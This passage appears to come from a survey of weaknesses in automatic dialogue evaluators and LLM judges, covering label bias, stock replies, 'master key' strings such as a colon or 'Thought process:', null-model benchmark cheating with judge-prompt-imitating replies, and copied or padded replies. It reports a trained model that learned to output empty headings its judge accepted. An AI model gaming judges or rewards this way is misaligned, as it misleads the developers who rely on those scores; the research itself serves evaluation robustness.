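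In a finished chatbot, however, a tag is a visible defect. A reply that starts with "user:" may also be a sign of a more serious fault, in which the language model continues the transcript by writing the other person's next turn as well as its own. An evaluator that gives such a reply full marks has missed a problem.

A higher score is wrong in both situations, so DialogRPT's increase is a clear error. UniEval's deduction is defensible and at worst too strict. Whether the GPT judges are wrong depends on the share of outright wins, which is unpublished. The average human rating of tagged replies would also help, because it would show how large a deduction is reasonable.

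### Labels that name the author

A speaker tag is part of the reply, but a label that identifies the reply's author can also appear outside it, in the judge's prompt. Researchers have recently studied these authorship labels in some detail, including on judges released in 2026.

Some labels name a particular model. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluate blog posts by the three models, with correct names, false names or no names. The name "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the post, and "Gemini" lowered them. False names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. Claude's evaluation of its own posts dropped 28 points when they carried Gemini's name. Because well-known models have reputations, these results cannot separate a judge's preference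 for itself from its opinion of a competitor.

Other labels describe the author or the text in general terms. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 to pick the better text in each pair and explain why. A label followed each text. The researchers then swapped the two labels, changed nothing else, and asked again. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of creative texts.

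They measured how much more often a judge picked the same text when it had the more favourable label. For example, a judge that chooses a text in 60% of cases when the label dates it to 2025, and in 30% when the label dates it to 1950, has a shift of 30 percentage points. They report a shift of 30 points for GPT-4o on the factual questions and 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku on the creative texts. Some choices may have shifted towards the text with the less favourable label and cancelled out others, so the labels could have changed more decisions than these figures suggest.

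Labels for the author had smaller effects, but the judges consistently preferred experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown authors. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the shift for GPT-4o on the factual questions was 18 points between "expert" and "unknown", and 7 points between "human" and "unknown".

The judges' explanations rarely revealed the labels' influence. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, the author label appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's explanations. On factual questions, the date label appeared often in the explanations of two judges, Gemma 3 (46%) and Qwen3 (57%), but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A judge's explanations are therefore not a reliable guide to whether a label has influenced it.

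A judge may also recognise and favour its own style, regardless of the label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the experiment by having ten models choose from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, so the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 ideas that would work well together. The same models then judged the selections on scales from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

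In the blind round, without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Most of this difference seems to reflect quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly all the other judges also rated them highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own work. It fell to almost nothing when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores. They also found no significant advantage in a second analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the preference to differ from judge to judge.

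For the labelled round, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally in the blind round, one by the judge itself and one by another model. They presented each selection separately, sometimes as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", and fitted this equation to the scores:

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual)

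The full version also adjusts for the individual judge and selection. "Label" records whose work the prompt claimed the selection was, and "actual" records whose work it was. β_L is the effect of claimed authorship, β_A is the effect of actual authorship, and β_LA shows whether the claim's effect differs when it is true.

Only β_L differed clearly from zero. The average score was about 4.9 with the "your own" label and about 4.5 with the other label, whether or not the claim was true. The lack of a clear effect for β_A is unsurprising, because the pairs had similar blind scores. The result for β_LA is more informative, because it suggests that a false label shifted scores as much as a true one. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Compared with the blind round, "your own" raised scores on average and "another language model" lowered them.

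A difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is small, but it can reverse the ranking of two selections of similar quality. The experiment used lists of story ideas, so the effect on conversational replies could be larger or smaller. The result is most relevant to systems in which a model writes several drafts and scores them itself. If the prompt calls one text "your own draft" and attributes another to a different model, that wording may cause part of the difference between their scores.

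## Fixed replies that ignore the question

A good evaluator should give a low score to a chatbot that sends the same reply to every message. How reliably LLM judges do this depends on the task. The better judges almost always score a stock phrase below a human reply when they rate replies in a conversation. But some of the same models accept a colon or the word "Solution" as the correct answer to a maths problem when they check answers against a reference.

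### "Hello" and "Cucumber" in the BEA 2023 competition

Baladón, Sastre and colleagues (2023), a team from Uruguay, tested fixed replies while preparing for the competition in which the "teacher:" tag improved GPT-4's rank. In *RETUYT-InCo at BEA 2023 Shared Task*, they compared ten systems they had built by prompting or fine-tuning open language models, using a fifth of the training data as a test set. They also scored two baselines, one that answered every student with "Hello" and one that always answered "Cucumber". The table shows the average scores on the competition's metrics.

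| Score | "Hello" | "Cucumber" | Range of the ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.861 | 0.723 | 0.700 to 0.854 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.667 to 0.842 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.832 | 0.764 | 0.682 to 0.847 |
| updown (upvotes) | 0.524 | 0.503 | 0.462 to 0.495 |
| human-vs-random (relevance) | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.592 to 0.912 |
| human-vs-machine | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.959 to 0.997 |

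"Hello" beat all ten systems on BERTScore's precision and on updown, DialogRPT's estimate of upvotes. For each word of the reply, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the real teacher's reply, and precision is the average of these similarities. A one-word reply therefore needs only one good match, which helps explain the high precision. Recall averages over the words of the teacher's reply instead, and on that score "Hello" beat only one system. On F1, which combines precision and recall, it still beat four.

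DialogRPT's scores for the two baselines, "Hello" and "Cucumber", were mixed. Even "Cucumber" scored higher than every system on updown and higher than eight of the ten systems on the human-vs-machine model. Only the relevance model gave both baselines clearly low scores. Baladón and colleagues write that DialogRPT correctly penalised "Hello" and that "Cucumber" consistently scored poorly, but this is true of only some of the scores.

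The paper does not report DialogRPT's composite score for the two baselines, but their low relevance scores would probably have kept it down. The composite is a popularity term multiplied by the average of the relevance and human-vs-machine scores. That average is about 0.63 for "Hello" and 0.95 for the team's system with the highest relevance score, so "Hello" would need a popularity term about 50% higher to match that system's composite.

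Baladón and colleagues used their own settings for both metrics and found that DialogRPT's scores depended heavily on how they passed it the conversation. Some test conversations also overlapped with the training data, which could have helped the trained systems but not the baselines. This makes the scores of "Hello" more striking.

### Stock phrases in the dialogue benchmark

LLM judges handle stock phrases much better. Vasselli and colleagues tested seven such phrases on the 100 DailyDialog conversations, using direct scores from five versions of GPT. The table gives the number of conversations in which each phrase scored at least as high as the human reply.

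| Stock phrase | GPT-3.5 (Nov. 2023) | GPT-3.5 (Jan. 2024) | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | GPT-4 (Jan. 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "I don't know, what do you think?" | 18 | 11 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| "I don't know, what do you think? I think" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 19 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
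| "I will do" | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4o scored these phrases at least as high as the human reply in only 1 to 4 conversations out of 100. The 30 for GPT-4 may be too high, because the published rate of 0.3 is the only one with a single decimal place and could be a misprint for 0.03. "Fantastic! how are you?" beat the human reply in 87% of cases when scored by ADEM, but succeeded in at most 5% of conversations with any of the GPT judges. The ADEM test used Twitter conversations, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

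The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 often gave good scores to two phrases, "I don't know, what do you think?" and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" Some of these scores may be reasonable, because both phrases return the turn to the other speaker, which is acceptable in many conversations. When the unfinished words "I think" followed the question, it got a good score no more than once with any judge, so the phrase apparently had to be well formed to score well.

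On DailyDialog, other judges did worse than GPT-4o, whose rate averaged 0.02 over all seven phrases. The average was 0.04 for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, 0.06 for both UniEval and Mixtral (an open model from late 2023), and 0.10 for Llama 2 (an open model from mid-2023). On Topical-Chat, UniEval's rate fell to 0.00, but the rates of the weaker LLM judges rose to 0.08 for Mixtral, 0.09 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for Llama 2. One would expect their rates to fall too, because the human replies in Topical-Chat are about three times as long as those in DailyDialog.

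Ties explain few of the stock phrases' successes. Weighted scores, which break most ties, cut GPT-4o's rate for speaker tags on DailyDialog from 0.27 to 0.03 but barely changed its rate for stock phrases, which went from 0.02 to 0.03. Llama 2's rate for stock phrases on Topical-Chat fell only from 0.14 to 0.10, so it scored some of them strictly higher than the human reply.

The wording of the prompt probably helped the judges. It describes a content score of 1 as "generic or boring" and lists "generic" among the reasons for the lowest overall score. The judges were thus explicitly told to mark down replies like "I don't know", and a prompt that only asks for a score from 1 to 5 might give such replies higher success rates. On the submetrics, grammatical stock phrases scored high on naturalness, as they should, but low on content and, with most judges, on relevance. Llama 2 was less consistent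 on relevance, which may partly explain its higher rate.

### Master keys

The yes/no judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had what looks like an easier task, since each prompt included the correct answer. The researchers, from Tencent AI Lab and three American universities, had noticed the problem when a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote little but "Thought process:", which its judge accepted. They then tested ten master keys:

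- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon;
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution";
- words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

Each master key served as the answer to 18,252 questions from five datasets. GSM8K (1,319 questions) contains primary-school arithmetic, MATH (5,000) secondary-school mathematics, and AIME (933) problems from a difficult American competition. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000) and NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover many other subjects.

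The general-purpose judges all received the same prompt, which contains the question, then the candidate answer under the heading "Solution Process", then the reference answer. The judge must compare only the final answers and reply YES or NO, choosing NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The correct verdict on a reply that is just a colon is therefore always NO. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so random variation is unlikely to have caused the errors.

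The table shows false positive rates in per cent. Each dataset's figure is an average over the ten master keys, and "worst" is the highest rate for any single key on any dataset. General-Verifier is a small model fine-tuned to check answers, and it used its own prompt.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
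| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (2025) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

GPT-4o did worst on GSM8K, where it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to about 707 of the 1,319 problems. o1 also had its worst result with this sentence on GSM8K. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on MATH, where it accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the problems.

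False positive rates vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none of the master keys on the multi-subject questions but more than a quarter of them on MATH and AIME. Within mathematics, GPT-4o and o1 did the opposite, with their highest rates on the easy problems of GSM8K and their lowest on AIME. o1's rate was 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on GSM8K, so a developer who tested it only on competition problems could easily miss its errors on primary-school arithmetic.

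Small differences between the keys also affect how often a judge accepts them. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a blank space for 35.9% of the problems and a colon for 24.4%, but a comma for only 0.3%. It accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of them, the Chinese translation for 25.0%, and the Spanish translation for 1.9%. General-Verifier comes close to the hypothetical judge described earlier, which accepts one phrase most of the time and nearly always rejects the rest. On AIME, it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the problems, a blank space for 50.5%, and each of the other eight keys for at most 6%.

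Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal how readily a judge accepts content-free answers. On VerifyBench, a public collection of answers with human labels, Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% correctly and GPT-4o 94.2%. When tested on content-free answers, however, Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many as GPT-4o. Accuracy tests probably miss this difference because they consist mostly of real attempts to answer the question, so a judge is seldom or never given an empty one.

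### Similar phrases and dummy answers

Ten phrases are a small sample of all possible content-free answers, so the researchers also searched automatically for others. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and single words from a simplified Wikipedia, worked solutions to maths problems, and a dictionary database. An encoder turned each entry into a vector that represents its meaning, and a program found the five entries closest to each of three of the English master keys. The researchers picked two of each five at random and tested them on GPT-4o.

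| New phrase | Similar to | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's do this step by step." | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 50.0 | 39.0 | 12.1 |
| "Let me solve it step by step." | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 42.8 | 35.9 | 10.9 |
| "Solution:" | "Solution" | 36.6 | 30.4 | 6.5 |
| "mental process" | "Thought process:" | 16.1 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| "The solution" | "Solution" | 7.6 | 13.1 | 1.9 |
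| "Thought experiment" | "Thought process:" | 4.8 | 7.9 | 0.3 |

Across all five datasets, the six new phrases had an average false positive rate of about 18%, compared with 28% for the three original keys. The search selected phrases for similar meaning, not for whether GPT-4o would accept them, so this rate suggests that many more such phrases exist. But similarity in meaning only roughly predicts whether GPT-4o will accept a phrase. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" nearly five times as often as "The solution", although the two mean practically the same thing.

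In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had LLM judges grade answers to trivia questions that come with lists of short reference answers. Most of the answers came from language models, but some were dummy answers such as "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question. These test for different weaknesses than a reply that is just a colon. A judge that relies on tone may accept "Yes" because it is a normal reply to a question, and a judge that relies on matching words may accept a repeated question because it contains many of the right topic words.

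Dummy answers are also a direct test for a judge that is too lenient, which the percentage of agreement with humans can hide. In an invented example, humans accept 80 answers out of 100 and the judge accepts all 100. They agree on 80%, which sounds respectable. Thakur and colleagues therefore also used Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance:

pi = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

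Scott's pi calculates the expected agreement from the pooled verdicts of both sides. In the example, 90% of these verdicts are "yes" and 10% are "no", so two drawn at random would agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Scott's pi is then (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. A dummy answer such as "Sure" would reveal the problem immediately, because this judge would accept it as the name of a river.

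### A 2026 test of open judges

Most of the judges above are one or two generations old. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges, one of them from 2026, using 14 fixed strings as replies to 471 maths problems. The strings included an opening brace, "Thought process:", random characters, and bare claims that the answer is correct.

The 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings. This is a marked improvement on the 2024 Qwen models, but the test covered only one new model, used maths problems, and included no commercial judges.

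The older judges varied widely in how often they accepted the fixed replies. xVerify, a verifier with half a billion parameters, never accepted any string for more than 0.4% of the problems. R1-Distill-Verifier, which has 1.5 billion, accepted the opening brace for 63% and "Thought process:" for 61%. The model it was fine-tuned from accepted the same two strings for 13% and 37%. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on genuine answers, raising its score from 0.933 to 0.979, but also much more likely to accept these two empty replies.

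Both studies tested General-Verifier and Qwen2.5-7B, and their results for Qwen2.5-7B differ widely. Lyu and colleagues found that it accepted "Thought process:" for 86% of their problems. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, it accepted the same phrase for 24.2% of MATH problems and 14.7% of GSM8K problems. The studies used different problems and probably different prompts. A false positive rate published for a model with one prompt and set of questions may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another setup.

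### Null models on public leaderboards

Fixed replies can also do well in comparisons between chat models, but only with much more effort. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction, in three popular benchmarks that all used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500), the judge compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4 and picks the better one. On MT-Bench (80 instructions), the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10.

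The researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts containing self-praise, such as claims to be accurate, complete and deserving of a high rating. None of those with reported results won more than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A text with a direct order to the judge to choose it won 0.0%.

They then wrote a structured reply by hand and later added an optimised prefix. The AlpacaEval figures in the table are length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' tendency to prefer longer replies.

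| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persuasive texts | below 1 | not reported | not reported |
| Structured reply | 76.8 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Structured reply with optimised prefix | 86.5 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model before October 2024 | 57.5 | 82.6 | 8.96 |

With the prefix, a program that gave the same reply to every instruction scored higher than the best verified chat model on all three benchmarks, although its lead on Arena-Hard-Auto was negligible. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length correction raised the structured reply's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%. The correction is meant to stop models from gaining an advantage from long replies, but here it rewarded a short reply with no useful content.

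The structured reply goes well beyond a superficial change, because it imitates the format of the judge's own prompt so that the judge treats part of the reply as the material it has to compare. Writing such a reply requires knowing the prompt, which is public for these benchmarks. An automatic search found the prefix by repeatedly querying GPT-4 with instructions other than the benchmarks' own. A chatbot might say "I don't know" by accident, but it is unlikely to produce text like this unless somebody designed or trained it to.

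The high win rates therefore show that a judge can confuse the reply with the prompt. They reveal very little about whether judges favor empty replies. The plain texts are the better comparison with "Hello", and the same version of GPT-4 almost always rejected them.

### Why a judge can reject "Hello" but accept a colon

GPT-4o scored "Hello" below the human reply in 99 of 100 conversations, yet accepted a colon as the answer to nearly a quarter of the GSM8K problems. This is partly because the dialogue test is easier to pass. The judge can overrate "Hello" with a 3 out of 5 and still pass if it gives the human reply a 4, whereas a yes/no judge fails whenever it accepts the colon.

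The reference answer also affects how a judge scores a fixed reply. In a conversation, nothing in the prompt makes up for what "Hello" lacks. When a judge checks a maths answer, however, the prompt already contains the correct number, and the judge has to detect that the candidate did not supply it. If it compares the reference with anything other than the candidate's answer, it may find a false match.

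The paper that introduced the master keys suggests that large judges may compare the reference with their own solution. In its experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally solved the problem itself and then checked whether its result agreed with the reference. Leaving the question out of the prompt greatly reduced false positives on maths problems, which makes sense if the judge needs the question to work out a solution. The idea also fits the results of GPT-4o and o1, which accepted more master keys on GSM8K, where they can solve nearly every problem, than on AIME.

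However, other results do not fit the explanation that judges solve the problems themselves. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 accepted master keys 82.0% of the time on AIME, although a model of that size and age can solve very few of those problems. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate was six times higher on AIME than on GSM8K, although solving the problems itself should have led to more matches on GSM8K, which is easier. General-Verifier's prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question, but the model still accepted "Thought process:" for most of the AIME problems.

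Another possibility is that the judge treats the reference answer as part of the candidate's answer. "Solution" and "Thought process:" look like headings, and the prompt for the general-purpose judges puts the reference answer soon after them. A judge that misses the boundary would find the correct number under the heading. This could explain why Llama 3 accepted empty answers to problems it could not solve. The explanation fits General-Verifier less well, because its prompt puts the reference before the candidate's answer.

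Giving the judge a master key as before, but with a wrong number as the reference, could help separate these two explanations. The judge should now answer NO if it compares the reference with its own correct solution, but it should still answer YES if it mistakes the reference for the candidate's answer, because it would be comparing the number with itself.

The verdicts available to a judge may also matter. Qwen2.5-72B rejected over 90% of constant strings when it used Deng and colleagues' five labels, but accepted two thirds of the master keys when it could answer only YES or NO. Labels such as "irrelevant" give a judge an obvious category for an answer with no content. But the two studies also used different strings, questions and prompts, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

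## Replies that repeat the conversation or the source text

A reply can consist largely of words that the evaluator has already read. It may be fluent and on topic, but the repeated part adds nothing. There are four main variants:

- copied turn: the other speaker's last turn comes back as the reply;
- copied prefix: the last turn appears again in front of a good reply;
- copied source: the reply is the fact, article or other text that the system was meant to use;
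- padding: the reply repeats its own content, either word for word or rephrased.

In the earlier waiter example, a copied turn just repeats the waiter's question. A reply with a copied prefix repeats the question and then answers it: "Would you like something to drink? Yes, a soda with ice, please." This is odd, but the waiter still knows what to bring.

### Copied turns in everyday conversation

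The table shows attack success rates on the 100 DailyDialog conversations, with ties counted as successes. The first four rows come from Vasselli and Watanabe, and the last from the larger 2025 benchmark.

| Evaluator | Copied turn | Copied prefix |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| UniEval | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
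| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Speaker tags and most stock phrases had success rates below 0.10 against UniEval, but a copied turn succeeded more often against UniEval than against any other evaluator. Because UniEval's scores almost never tie, it must have scored the copied turn strictly higher than the human reply in about two thirds of the conversations. Some of the successes against GPT-3.5 are probably ties.

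The copied prefix succeeded more often than the copied turn with every evaluator, probably because the good reply is still there and the prefix succeeds as long as the evaluator doesn't lower the score for the extra sentence. UniEval raised the reply's score when the sentence was added in 85 of 100 conversations. An evaluator that rewards copying is especially risky in training, where Deriu and colleagues saw systems learn to repeat the conversation.

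GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost always scored the copied turn below the human reply. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that GPT-4 may keep better track of who said what.

When scored by UniEval, replies that repeat the context beat the human reply at an average rate of only 0.04 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.76 on DailyDialog. The Topical-Chat figure averages three rates, including the one for replies that copy the supplied fact. None of the three can be higher than about 0.13, so replies that copy the fact rarely beat the human reply either.

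This large difference may have several causes. UniEval's training examples came from Topical-Chat, where the human replies are longer. Vasselli and Watanabe also had to adapt UniEval to DailyDialog, which has no supplied facts. They rewrote its question about content, dropped two of its five submetrics, and gave content and relevance 80% of the weight. These changes raised its Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.198 to 0.347, but they may also have raised the scores of copied turns, which are likely to score high on relevance. Running the original version on the same copied turns would show whether they did.

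### Why training on random replies rewards copying

Vasselli and Watanabe attribute the problem to the way developers usually train relevance models. Such a model needs examples of relevant and irrelevant replies, but a collection of real conversations contains only relevant ones. The usual solution has three steps:

1. Take a conversation and label the reply that really followed it as relevant.
2. Take a reply from a different conversation, chosen at random, and label it as irrelevant.
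3. Adjust the model until it gives the true reply a higher score than the random one.

RUBER, a learned metric from 2018 that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, learns in this way with a margin ranking loss. In its basic form, this is

loss = max(0, m − s(true) + s(random))

where s is the model's score and m is the margin by which the true reply should win. Training reduces the loss, which reaches zero once the true reply is ahead by m. After that, the pair teaches the model nothing more, whatever the reason for the difference in scores.

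Topic is the easiest difference to find. A random reply usually comes from a conversation about something else, so it shares few words with the current conversation. A model can therefore do well by measuring how similar a reply is to it.

Suppose a simple model ignores words like "the" and "did" and computes the share of a reply's remaining words that also occur in the previous turn. The previous turn is "Did you feed the cat this morning?"

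| Reply | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the cat ate some tuna." | true reply | 0.33 |
| "The next train leaves at nine." | random reply | 0.00 |
| "Did you feed the cat this morning?" | copied turn | 1.00 |
| "Did you feed the cat this morning? Yes, the cat ate some tuna." | copied prefix | 0.67 |
| "The cat museum opens every morning." | irrelevant, shared words | 0.50 |
| "Yes, before breakfast." | good, no shared words | 0.00 |

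Training includes only the first two types of reply, and the model separates them perfectly. It never learns that overlap can be too high, so it gives the copied turn the highest possible score. Real models also compare meanings, but a copy has exactly the same meaning as the original.

### A test with irrelevant replies that share words

In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) examined this weakness using replies like the one about the cat museum. They asked annotators to write irrelevant replies using words from the conversation or closely related ones. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and an irrelevant reply offers the other speaker a piece of cake before the gym. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has five such replies and five relevant ones for each of about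 11,000 conversations.

They then built DEB, a learned metric based on the language model BERT, and measured how accurately it separated relevant from irrelevant replies after each stage of training. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training | Relevant vs random (%) | Relevant vs irrelevant with shared words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before dialogue training | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| plus Reddit, with random replies | 84.2 | 59.8 |
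| plus DailyDialog++, with random replies | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| plus DailyDialog++, with both kinds of irrelevant reply | 88.7 | 92.7 |

The Reddit stage of DEB's training used 654 million true replies and as many random ones. It improved DEB's accuracy by more than 11 points on random replies, but by less than 2 on irrelevant replies that shared words with the conversation. Including irrelevant replies of this kind in training raised accuracy on them by 26 points without lowering accuracy on random replies.

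These results strongly support Vasselli and Watanabe's explanation, although none of the test replies was an exact copy. The last figure may also overstate DEB's performance. The irrelevant replies averaged 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so DEB could have learned to associate length with irrelevance.

The explanation covers learned metrics but not GPT-3.5, a general language model that did not learn to score replies from such pairs. Its prompt may partly explain its scores for copied replies. A copied human turn is normally grammatical, so it should score well on grammaticality. The prompt defines relevance as both fitting the conversation and contributing to it, and GPT-3.5 may have scored copies highly for fitting even though they contribute nothing.

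### Overlap, length and perplexity as spurious cues

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) uses the term "spurious correlate" for a cue that tracks human ratings on the usual test data without measuring quality. The relationship disappears on test data designed to break it.

For the general quality of a reply, they examined its length and its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Neither takes the conversation into account, yet a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings on Topical-Chat better than any of the three learned metrics compared. DialogRPT correlated more with length (0.272) than with human ratings (0.117) on Topical-Chat, and the same was true on DailyDialog (0.359 and 0.025).

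Word overlap matters most for groundedness, or whether a supplied text supports the reply. Durmus and colleagues measured overlap by coverage, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the source, and density, the average length of the passages copied from it. A reply that copies the whole source has 100% coverage and very high density.

Both measures agreed with human judgements of groundedness better than the two learned metrics tested, USL-H and MNLI+Adv. USL-H had a correlation of 0.298 with the human judgements but 0.515 with density. For MNLI+Adv, the correlations were 0.373 and 0.514.

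These correlations alone don't prove that the metrics rely on overlap. A reply that keeps to its source will often reuse the source's words, so even a good metric should correlate somewhat with density. An experiment with news summaries provides stronger evidence. Durmus and colleagues tested how often DAE, a learned metric that checks whether an article supports its summary, ranked two summarisation systems in the same order as people did. Across all pairs of 16 systems, DAE's ranking matched people's 80.4% of the time, about as often as density alone (81.0%).

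They then compared only accurate systems that copied little. DAE's accuracy fell to 37.9%, and density's to 40.5%. These systems are close in quality and so harder to rank, but that alone should not push accuracy below about 50%. DAE evidently had little else to base its rankings on once overlap was no longer a useful signal.

### The whole source as a summary or translation

Some metrics score a copy of the entire article higher than a summary written by a person, even though the copy summarizes nothing. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 100 news articles. UniEval's average overall score was 0.864 for the human summaries and 0.920 for the copied articles. The copies scored higher on coherence, consistency and relevance, and almost the same on fluency.

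He and colleagues point out that copying does not strictly harm any of these four qualities. An article is consistent with itself and covers all of its own main points. UniEval's answers to the separate questions may therefore be reasonable, while the overall score is misleading because none of the questions is about length. The same applies to groundedness in conversation, since a copied fact is by definition supported by the source.

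He et al. tested translation metrics by submitting the German source text in place of its English translation. COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference translation, gave these copies an average of 0.126, higher than the 0.114 it gave human translations. The ordinary version of COMET, which also uses a reference translation, gave the human translations 0.531 and the copies −0.079. He et al. explain that COMET-QE does not check which language the output is in, and they recommend comparing submissions with the source and rejecting copies.

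### Padding within a reply

Repetition inside a reply can mislead metrics based on perplexity. For a text of n words, perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability that a language model gives the next word. (In practice, the units are tokens, which are often shorter than words.) Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and some metrics treat it as a sign of fluency.

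Suppose a model gives each word of a four-word reply a probability of 0.05, so the reply's perplexity is 20. Suppose the reply then repeats those four words, and the model, having just read them, gives each a probability of 0.8. The perplexity of the whole reply falls to 5, so the repetition makes the text look much more fluent.

He et al. found the same effect in Wikipedia paragraphs, using a large version of GPT-2. The original paragraphs had an average perplexity of 21.8. Repeating the last four tokens ten times at the end lowered it to 15.5, and repeating them thirty times lowered it to 8.1. RoBERTa, which predicts each word from the words on both sides, also assigned higher probability to the repetitive versions. USR's fluency submetric works in a similar way, so it may have the same weakness.

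LLM judges can also favour answers padded with paraphrases of their own content. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this with a "repetitive list" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 language-model answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. The judge compared the two versions and failed if it preferred the longer one.

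Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three had correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Ties did not count as failures, so a judge failed only when it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 had written the added lists, which might have given it a reason to favour them, but it usually didn't. With only 23 answers, however, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

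These results are from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with judges from 2025 or 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that judges prefer longer answers even when the extra material is repetitive, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the general preference for length at 10–20%. Both present the bias as already known, so they are weak evidence about current judges.

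The longer versions in Dev and colleagues' 2026 tests don't settle the question either, because the tests measured how often judges matched a target label, not whether longer texts scored higher.

### When repetition is reasonable

People often repeat each other, so some of these manipulated replies may deserve a good score. "Good morning!" is a normal answer to "Good morning!", and a receptionist may repeat a booking before confirming it.

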